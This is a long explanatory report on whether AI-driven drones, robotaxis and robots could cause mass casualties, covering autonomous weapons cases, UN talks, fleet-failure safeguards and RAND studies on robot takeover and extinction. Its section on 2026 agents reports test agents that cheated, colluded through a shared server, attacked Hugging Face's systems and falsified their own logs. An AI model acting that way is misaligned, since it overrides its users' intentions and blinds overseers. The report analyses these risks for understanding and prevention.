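Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's short-range attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the pilot's skill. This is the best-known estimate for short-range drones, but its wide range suggests how uncertain it is, and it is already old for a war in which both drones and defences change within months.

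Drone production is a poor predictor of civilian deaths. Russia's claimed output for 2024 comes to about 6,600 drones for every civilian that short-range drones killed in the war that year. Most of those drones were for use against soldiers and equipment, and many were unarmed, lost or still in storage. An army could therefore raise the civilian toll much faster by changing where it aims its drones than by opening a new factory.

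### Who selects the target

Journalists and officials call many different weapons "AI drones". What separates them is who or what selects the target.

| Kind of drone | What selects the target | What steers at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted | a pilot, during the flight | the pilot |
| Preprogrammed | a person, before launch | an autopilot |
| "Last mile" guidance | a pilot, during the flight | the drone |
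| Self-targeting | the drone, within limits that people set before launch | the drone |

A pilot usually watches the drone's camera through video goggles and steers by radio or fibre-optic cable. With last-mile guidance, the pilot picks a target and the drone's software follows it for the final stretch. Only self-targeting drones are autonomous weapons, because they select a target without further human action.

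The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons in nearly the same way. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2022), such a weapon starts a strike itself when its sensors detect something that fits a general description of a target. The definition doesn't require AI. Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons* reports that Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, counts anti-personnel mines and the missile defences on warships as autonomous weapons. A mine is set off by whoever steps on it, so by this definition simple autonomous weapons have been killing people for generations.

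Gisel considers the ships' defences a limited risk, because they fire at incoming missiles with a recognisable signature, usually over open sea. He is more worried about offensive weapons that search for a target over land, where civilians may be nearby.

The UN's casualty figures don't separate drones by their degree of autonomy. According to Bluewin, pilots control the short-range drones in the count through video goggles, so people probably selected the targets in nearly all of those attacks. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that, until the summer of 2026, neither Russia nor Ukraine had used machine vision on a large scale except for the last stage of an attack.

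### The disputed Libya case

In 2021, many news reports suggested that an autonomous weapon might already have killed people. The reports relied on a few sentences by a UN Panel of Experts about fighting in Libya in March 2020, when Turkish-backed government forces pushed back the troops of Khalifa Haftar, who had besieged Tripoli. In the passage, which ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints, the panel wrote that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating soldiers. It named the Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, as one of the autonomous weapons involved.

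The panel's wording supports a much weaker claim than the headlines made. The panel attributed the attacks to uncrewed combat aircraft "or" autonomous weapons, so it is unclear which of them struck the convoys. "Remotely engaged" is also an odd way to describe what a weapon does when acting alone. The panel added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity", but a drone that can attack without a connection may still have had one during the attacks.

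It is unclear whether anyone died. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) and Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) point out that the panel didn't say so for certain. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) says the passage implies that soldiers probably died. It quotes Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst of drones and unconventional weapons, who wrote that such an event would be "a new chapter in autonomous weapons".

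STM denied that the drone could carry out autonomous strikes, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. The company had obvious reasons to deny it, so its denial doesn't settle the matter either. Without video, software records or named victims, Libya is a possible but unconfirmed case of autonomous killing.

### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented claim comes from Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 15 km from the front. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone descended towards a petrol station, hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. In August, The New York Times reported that the drone had chosen its own target. El País (Uruguay)'s *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* gives the Times's account in Spanish.

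Ukrainian officers and drone experts think that operators programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station and that its software then chose the exact point to strike, most likely propane tanks.

- The drone flew in a group of about six, and none of them transmitted radio signals.
- The drones had cameras but no antennas, so no pilot could have steered them by radio.
- Each had a commercial minicomputer made by Nvidia, the American chip company.
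- The computer's memory was unencrypted. Investigators said that it held pictures of the terrain and code for recognising certain kinds of objects.

A missing antenna proves little, because a drone on a preprogrammed route doesn't need one. The New York Times argues that such a drone wouldn't need an Nvidia computer either, but it could use one to find its way by comparing the ground with stored pictures. The code is therefore the decisive evidence, but only Ukrainian officials and experts have described it.

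Nvidia confirmed that the computers were its product, based on photographs of two other drones, which had failed to explode. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people doesn't appear in the article.

Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* adds that her assessment depends on the findings being confirmed. The evidence is much stronger than in Libya because there are victims, a date and hardware that reporters have seen. But it comes from one side in the war, and no neutral investigator has published an analysis of the software.

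Ukraine has run its own tests. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently been dismissed as defence minister, said a fully autonomous system had attacked fuel stores and military equipment in Russian-occupied Crimea without killing any civilians.

If the account is right, people chose the city and the petrol station, and the software chose only the final aiming point. The drone appears to have missed. Three deaths are a tiny part of the 2026 death toll from drones, so the case matters mainly as evidence that armies have begun to use self-targeting drones in populated places.

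### What has limited casualties

Most drones are small, so they carry little explosive and usually harm only people close to the impact. In October, glide bombs killed more civilians in Ukraine than short-range drones did, though the militaries almost certainly used far fewer bombs than drones.

Defences stop many drones before they reach their targets. Jamming drowns out the pilot's radio signal with noise, while guns, missiles and other drones destroy drones in the air. Nets provide a cheap barrier, and Reuters describes them strung along Ukraine's front-line roads, where patrols also shoot drones down. In several Ukrainian cities, police are training people to protect farmers and repair crews, according to Bluewin. This protection slows farm work, and farmers in one district now harvest three to five hectares a day instead of 30.

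Strong wind, ice and fog can ground a small drone or block its camera's view. But drones can also keep a war going in bad weather. According to allAfrica, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, warned in May that drones would let fighting in Sudan continue through the rainy season, when ground fighting usually slows.

Armies also need a steady supply of drones and trained pilots. An ordinary attack drone is lost when it strikes. A remotely piloted drone takes up a pilot's whole attention, and pilots in Ukraine have become prime targets.

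Autonomy would ease some of these limits much more than others.

| Limit | Effect of autonomy |
|---|---|
| Number of pilots | Much weaker, because nobody has to steer each drone |
| Jamming of the pilot's signal | Much weaker, because the drone doesn't depend on the signal |
| Small loads | None |
| Nets, guns and other interception | Little, because these work whoever is steering |
| Weather | Little, and fog may be worse for a drone that relies on its camera |
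| Supply of drones | None, and each drone also needs a computer |

The computers used in Zaporizhzhia cost only a few hundred dollars each, so they are a small obstacle to autonomy. Where pilots are scarcer than drones, autonomy could let an army fly many more of the drones it already has. Once all of those are flying, production again limits how many it can use.

Autonomy would also make it easier for a small group to start a large attack. The group could launch a thousand self-targeting drones without pilots, any of whom might refuse an order or notice a mistake. If the drones all ran the same software, one error in recognising targets would affect every drone at once, while human pilots are more likely to make different mistakes.

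Some experts argue that autonomy could protect civilians. An artillery shell or unguided bomb hits whatever is where it lands, while a drone that recognises objects could in principle break off an attack if it detected civilians. The ICRC replies that people's status can change after a weapon is activated. The laws of war protect soldiers who surrender or are wounded, but the software may not detect the surrender or injury.

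Better recognition could prevent accidents by an army that is trying to spare civilians, but it would not protect people whom an army attacks on purpose. Local air-defence officials in Zaporizhzhia said Russia's tests there were aimed at civilian sites as well as recruitment offices.

### Whether swarms are weapons of mass destruction

Kallenborn's *Swarming Drones* describes a swarm as drones that collaborate to achieve shared objectives, and dates the first use in combat to Israel in May 2021. By that definition, many drones in the air at once are not necessarily a swarm. The group in Zaporizhzhia transmitted no radio signals, so the drones probably weren't coordinating.

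Kallenborn argues that armed, fully autonomous swarms should count as weapons of mass destruction. START's *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, the announcement of a talk he gave, compares their potential with that of chemical weapons, non-contagious biological weapons and possibly small nuclear weapons. In his view, a large enough swarm could exceed any number of deaths chosen as the threshold for mass destruction. He also argues that autonomous decision-making is too limited, and swarms too complex, for such weapons to distinguish reliably between civilians and soldiers.

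Scale alone does not set armed drones apart from other weapons, because enough rifles or artillery shells could also exceed any casualty threshold. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls autonomous weapons scalable because they select their own targets, so their number does not depend on the number of people available to fire them. A million rifles, by contrast, need a million people. Russell helped to make *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film in which tiny drones hunt people in large numbers.

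Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst and former soldier, called the film's scenario unrealistic. He argued that governments had no reason to mass-produce tiny drones to kill civilians, that defences against drones already existed, and that terrorists would struggle to obtain military weapons in large quantities. Russell and several colleagues replied that mass production was realistic and that defences against large numbers of drones were unproven.

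Evidence from the wars since then partly supports each side. Russia and Ukraine mass-produce small armed drones, which seems to weaken Scharre's point about production, though they make them mainly for the battlefield. His point about defences has more support, since nets, guns and jamming stop a large share of drones and only 5 percent got through in the June raid. Kallenborn accepts that swarms are vulnerable to interference with their information and depend on a strong industrial base. That requirement is a serious obstacle for a terrorist group but a much smaller one for a large state.

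Whether armed drone swarms count as weapons of mass destruction depends partly on the definition. The National Interest's *The U.S. Army's New Weapon of Mass Destruction* reports that the United States government alone has at least 20 definitions. Some cover only nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which would exclude swarms however many people they killed. Others include high explosives, and under American criminal law even an ordinary bomb is a weapon of mass destruction. Kallenborn's *In Defense of ‘WMD’* acknowledges that people also associate the term with the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

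The more important disagreement is about facts. Chemical and nuclear weapons have already caused mass casualties, whereas there is no public record of an autonomous swarm killing more than 50 people, and nobody knows how well defences would hold against such a swarm. But Kallenborn and Russell are right that autonomy removes the need for one pilot per drone, and no law of physics limits how many drones a state could launch together, so swarms are a credible future means of causing mass casualties.

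### Armed ground robots and humanoids

Ground robots have killed far fewer people than armed drones. In 2016, police in Dallas used a remotely controlled bomb-disposal robot to kill a gunman. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade said it had carried out an attack near Kharkiv using only ground robots and drones. Armies in Ukraine use ground robots mostly to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. The robots can carry more than a small drone can, but mud, ditches and rubble stop them, and they are slow enough to be easy to hit.

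Humanoid robots have also appeared at the Ukrainian front, according to Rzeczpospolita, which expects armed ones to follow. Humanoids could be useful inside buildings, but they are much less suited to causing mass casualties than small drones because they are slower and cost far more.

### Negotiations at the United Nations

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

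The ICRC wants a binding treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons whose effects users can't predict and those that target people. The treaty would let countries keep other autonomous weapons, such as ships' missile defences, with restrictions. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an autonomous weapons instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

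The convention's review conference in Geneva the following month agreed on less. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. About 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

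On 21 November, after a week of talks, the conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument. The experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

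Governments have moved from discussing the subject to drafting a text, but any country that opposes binding rules can still block them in 2028. Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as other governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty could be stricter, but the countries that make the most advanced weapons might not join, just as the United States and Russia have not joined the mine or cluster munitions treaties.

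Even a complete ban on autonomous weapons would have prevented few of the drone deaths the UN has verified, because people apparently selected the targets in nearly all of those attacks. The laws of war already prohibit deliberate attacks on civilians, whatever the weapon. For Sudan, Türk has instead called for stopping other countries from supplying the two sides with armed drones.

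## Mass harm through civilian machines

Some civilian machines hold so much energy, or so many people, that a single failure can kill more than 50. Wireless connections can also let one fault reach thousands of smaller machines at once. Unlike the drones that armies arm and aim to kill large numbers of people, cars, humanoids and factory equipment carry no weapons, and their makers try to keep them from hurting anyone.

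### Two crashes and a gas leak

Faulty software in a civilian machine has already caused mass casualties, without any AI. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 189 and 157 people. On both flights, a program repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. Each death toll was more than three times the threshold in the Californian and New York laws.

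Industrial plants can cause greater harm. In December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people in the surrounding city. No robots were involved, and several of the plant's safety systems were switched off or out of order.

An AI system in charge of an airliner or a chemical plant could cause mass casualties without a robot body. Robotaxis carry only a few passengers each, so many would have to fail together to cause mass casualties. The danger depends mostly on which existing machines people let the AI control and what else can stop those machines.

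### How many robotaxis there are

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has the largest American driverless fleet. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports 4,000 cars in October 2026 and a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf) adds an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks.

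In China, Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and aimed to have 3,500 by the end of the year, according to 每经网's *小马智行三季度Robotaxi收入占比首度逼近四成，经营杠杆效应逐步显现* (2026). Its rival WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles at the end of July, according to 虎嗅网's *小马智行* (2026). These three companies together had about 8,600 vehicles. The world total is higher because it also includes robotaxis from Tesla and Baidu's Apollo Go, which The Straits Times' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* calls China's largest robotaxi service.

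Goldman Sachs expects about 1 million robotaxis worldwide in 2030 and 6 million in 2035, up from roughly 7,000 in 2025, according to Global Times' *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem*. The fleet would have to double about every eight months to reach a million by 2030. Waymo's plan for 2027 calls for faster growth than that, but it is weak support for a five-year forecast because it covers only one company and 14 months.

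For a single incident, the number of cars in one city matters more than the world total. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates that Waymo has over 1,200 cars in San Francisco, over 900 in Los Angeles and over 500 in Phoenix. The Los Angeles service area is about 310 km², so it has roughly three cars per square kilometre.

Ordinary cars form much larger connected fleets. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States and fixed them with an over-the-air software update. Most such cars have a driver who can brake, unlike an empty robotaxi.

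Humanoid robots are a smaller concern for now, because their reach is short and the roughly 38,000 shipped in the first nine months of 2026 went to many different customers.

### Why coincidence can't produce a mass-casualty event

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). The company reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over that distance, those rates come to about 180 injury crashes for Waymo and about 1,020 for human drivers.

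At that rate, separate accidents will never add up to one large incident. Suppose San Francisco's 1,200 cars are all on the road and average 15 miles an hour. They would have 0.012 injury crashes an hour, or one every three and a half days. If crashes happen independently, the chance of 51 in the same hour is roughly

$$\frac{0.012^{51}}{51!} \approx 10^{-164}$$

which is zero for any practical purpose. Anything that injured 50 people at once would need a common cause, such as a bad update, a fault that every car shares, or somebody who had taken control of the fleet. Waymo's good record is therefore little evidence about this risk. A fleet could be several times safer than human drivers every day for years and still have one flaw in all its cars.

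A rough formula shows what matters. If $n$ machines have the same fault, each would seriously injure $q$ people on average if nothing intervened, and protections stop a share $s$ of them in time, then the expected number of injuries is

$$I = n\,q\,(1-s)$$

If a fault reached 1,200 cars and one in five would injure somebody ($q = 0.2$), 240 people would be hurt without any protection. Independent brakes that stopped nine cars in ten would reduce that number to 24. If the fault were also caught after reaching only 1 percent of the cars, the expected number of injuries would fall to about 0.2.

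These inputs are invented, but a larger fleet does increase the possible harm, so protections that are adequate today may not be in 2028. If San Francisco keeps its present share of Waymo's cars, a fleet of 20,000 would put 6,000 there. With the same fault and the same brakes, 120 people would be injured. The brakes would have to stop about 96 percent of the cars to keep injuries at 50 or below.

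### Protections between a fault and many injuries

The formula has a fixed $s$, but a fault that also disables the brakes would reduce it to zero. Engineers therefore try to keep safety equipment separate from whatever it protects against. A chemical plant usually has one computer to run the process and another, with its own sensors and valves, whose only function is to shut the process down when a temperature or pressure passes a limit. Devices without software back up both computers. Relief valves, for example, open when the pressure gets too high. If an AI system ran the first computer badly, the second could still shut the process down, and the relief valves could still release pressure.

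The 737 MAX lacked this separation at the crucial point, since its program relied on one sensor and could move the tail stabilizer. The Bhopal plant had protections, but its owners had not kept them working. Separate equipment helps only if operators maintain it and don't connect it to the main system for convenience.

Local stopping means that each machine can stop itself without instructions from a distant server. A robotaxi that loses its connection or detects a fault should slow down and pull over. Stopping safely is much easier for a car than for a two-legged robot, which may fall on somebody, or for an aircraft, which has to land first.

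A machine can also hurt someone while trying to stop safely. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres underneath it. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change the software. The robotaxi injured one person, but any car in the fleet could have made the same mistake.

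Staged updates limit $n$. A company sends new software to a few machines first and extends the update only if nothing goes wrong. The security firm CrowdStrike skipped this step for one file in July 2024, when it sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. Staging works well against accidents that show up quickly, but it helps much less against a flaw that stays hidden until a certain date or situation, because the first few machines will seem to work normally.

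Human operators are the last of these protections, and companies keep their number low because robotaxis are meant to save drivers' wages. Waymo needs remote operators to help its cars in difficult situations and depot staff to charge and maintain them, according to UA.News' *Waymo aims to expand its robotaxi fleet to 20,000 vehicles*. One operator can handle a few cars that need help, but not a thousand.

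A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 gave a mild example. Traffic lights went dark, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road and blocked it. Waymo explained that the cars had sent its remote staff a surge of requests for confirmation. The cars failed together but in the safe direction, and the result was a traffic jam. (A traffic jam can still cost lives if an ambulance is stuck in it.)

### What RAND proposes for robots

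*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, examines what might happen if somebody took over robots in large numbers. Robots, like other computers, can have security flaws that let outsiders take control. The paper's main concern is a flaw that many robots share, combined with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. A single software update might then put millions of robots under an attacker's control.

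They also think that the benefits of robots will outweigh the risks in most settings, and that existing security practices could reduce the risks if companies applied them properly. Their further proposals are not rules in force anywhere by virtue of the paper, but several would act directly on the quantities in the formula:

- limits on a robot's speed, range of motion and torque, so that it can do less damage whatever its instructions;
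- software updates only while the robot is at rest and wired to an authorised charging station;
- an encrypted channel through which authorised people can redirect or stop the robot;
- a safe way to shut down, in which the robot avoids people first and important infrastructure second;
- human monitoring at the critical points of any hazardous operation.

Physical limits are the most dependable safeguard on the list, because a hacker can't give a weak motor more torque. They also reduce a robot's usefulness the most, since a robot with a weak grip can't lift a patient or a wall panel. Vermeer and colleagues accept that nearly every restriction on capability makes a robot less useful. They suggest giving each robot only the abilities its job needs, which favours robot vacuum cleaners over humanoids, whose makers are trying to build a machine that can do any job.

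The update rule would stop anyone from changing a robot's software while it is working, but it could delay an urgent repair until the robot returned to its charger. For a fleet of robotaxis, the delay would usually last hours, which seems acceptable.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise, run four times, in which players took the roles of senior American security officials. The players first responded to a huge cyberattack of unknown origin, then learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading. Many thought that current capabilities would be insufficient. They wanted a plan, made in advance, for finding and shutting down compromised systems, including robots. They also wanted to know quickly who or what was responsible, because the right response to a foreign government differs from the right response to a runaway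 program.

The exercise is some evidence that the United States has no plan to switch off large numbers of robots, since people with relevant experience looked for one and didn't think there was one. It isn't evidence that such an attack is likely, because its designers decided that the agents would succeed.

### What AI agents did in 2026

AI agents are programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision. In July 2026, hundreds of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents belonged to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which was testing how well they could attack practice software. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on a six-day investigation at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models,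 and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other. Mistakes in the test made some agents' tasks impossible, and those agents began looking for ways to cheat. They discovered that a shared server for downloading software could also carry messages. About 1,200 agents eventually used it to post more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents assigned work to others, and some took part in experiments even though they risked failing their own tasks. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked.

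The agents in the investigation attacked servers, scoring software and their own records, and none of the main findings involves physical machinery. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. These kinds of misbehaviour are also digital. So there is good evidence that agents have accessed external computer systems without permission, but no comparable evidence that any has taken over a vehicle, a robot or a plant.

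The absence of physical incidents is only mildly reassuring, because these agents were working on software tasks and had no use for a physical machine. They showed no sign of trying to hurt anyone, but they went too far in pursuit of a score. An agent running a factory might damage it for an equally trivial reason.

The incident matters most for protections that rely on monitoring what an AI system does. Agents researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small successful falsifications in about 7 percent of the records they evaluated. Human supervision is a weak safeguard when the operator relies on logs that the AI can edit. A relief valve or a speed limit built into the motor still works if the logs are false.

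One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot". That fairly describes the agents' coordination and deception. However, the records were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

The incident also makes some earlier reassurances seem outdated. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that existing systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do that, AI would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. In July the agents made some progress on hiding their actions and evading oversight. Of these abilities, gaining access to real-world systems, or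 at least to physical ones, has the least evidence from 2026.

### RAND's study of human extinction

Extinction is an enormously higher bar than 50 casualties, but it is where researchers have thought hardest about what an AI system would physically need. In 2025, RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

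The team consisted of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively a threat to human survival, because people are too numerous, adaptable and spread out. They then tried to disprove this by examining whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or changes to the climate, setting aside whether it would want to.

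Vermeer's team found that killing everyone would be very hard. They think a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Even a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would spare more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough for humanity to recover. But the team couldn't rule out extinction through engineered disease or deliberate, extreme warming. Either would take intentional, sustained effort against people trying to prevent it.

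The team concluded that an AI would need four things, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

1. an objective of causing extinction;
2. control of the physical systems that create the threat;
3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough;
4. the ability to carry on without people to support it.

Robots become relevant with the fourth requirement, which The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) gives as operating "without human maintainers". People currently supply the electricity, cooling and spare parts that computers need. Once society began to collapse, the AI would have to keep its own hardware running while it finished wiping out humanity.

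Existing robots couldn't do that for long. With a mean time between failures of 400 hours and nobody to repair them, only 0.7 percent would still be working after 2,000 hours, or about twelve weeks, of continuous running. A force of 38,000 humanoids would shrink to about 260. Robots that could repair each other would last longer, but they would still need new gearboxes, motors and chips, which take a large part of the industrial economy to produce.

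Extinction may be more likely than it sounds when it requires all four abilities, because the abilities aren't independent. An AI that is good enough at persuasion could get people to hand over physical systems and build robots for it. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four abilities, perhaps without meaning to. He still opposes halting AI development, because people care about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain.

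The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that the study underrates what an AI could do after humanity had lost control. The AI would have no reason to hurry, so it could take as long as it needed to deal with survivors in remote places. This is a good objection to estimates based on a single catastrophe. But the objection assumes the loss of control, which is the step that needs the most explaining.

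### Whether an AI would need robots of its own

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superhuman AI wouldn't need robots at first. It could get money over the internet and pay or persuade people to do physical work, many of them without knowing whom they were working for. It could have its own machines later. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know the details. They compare the situation to a chess game against a far stronger player, where a spectator can predict the winner without predicting the moves.

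Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect change to come much more slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to adopt those products as separate steps. Adoption depends on how fast organisations, laws and habits change, and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They also doubt that anyone would give an AI system control of something important before it had proved reliable in smaller roles.

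Robotaxis fit their account fairly well. Google began its self-driving project, now Waymo, in 2009, and 17 years later it has about 4,000 cars. Regulators, crash statistics and the cost of each vehicle slowed its growth. But a plan to expand the fleet fivefold in 14 months suggests that growth can speed up abruptly once a machine has been shown to work.

The two sides are partly describing different things. Narayanan and Kapoor explain how fast people will choose to adopt AI, while Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a system that acts without waiting for people to adopt it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't wait either, which counts against relying on institutional limits alone, but we can learn little from the attack about physical limits. A system would still need time to hire people, some of whom would become suspicious, and it couldn't build a factory in a week however intelligent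 it was.

Whether persuasion can replace robots also depends on the goal. An AI that wanted to outlast humanity would have to keep people alive and working until machines could do all their jobs, which would give people time to notice and respond if they were looking. An AI that wasn't trying to preserve itself would have no reason to wait, and neither would a person using one to kill. The need for human upkeep is therefore a serious obstacle to extinction, but it offers almost no protection against an attack or accident that kills 50 people. Preventing those deaths depends far more on the separate shutdown systems in plants and vehicles than on the number of robots.
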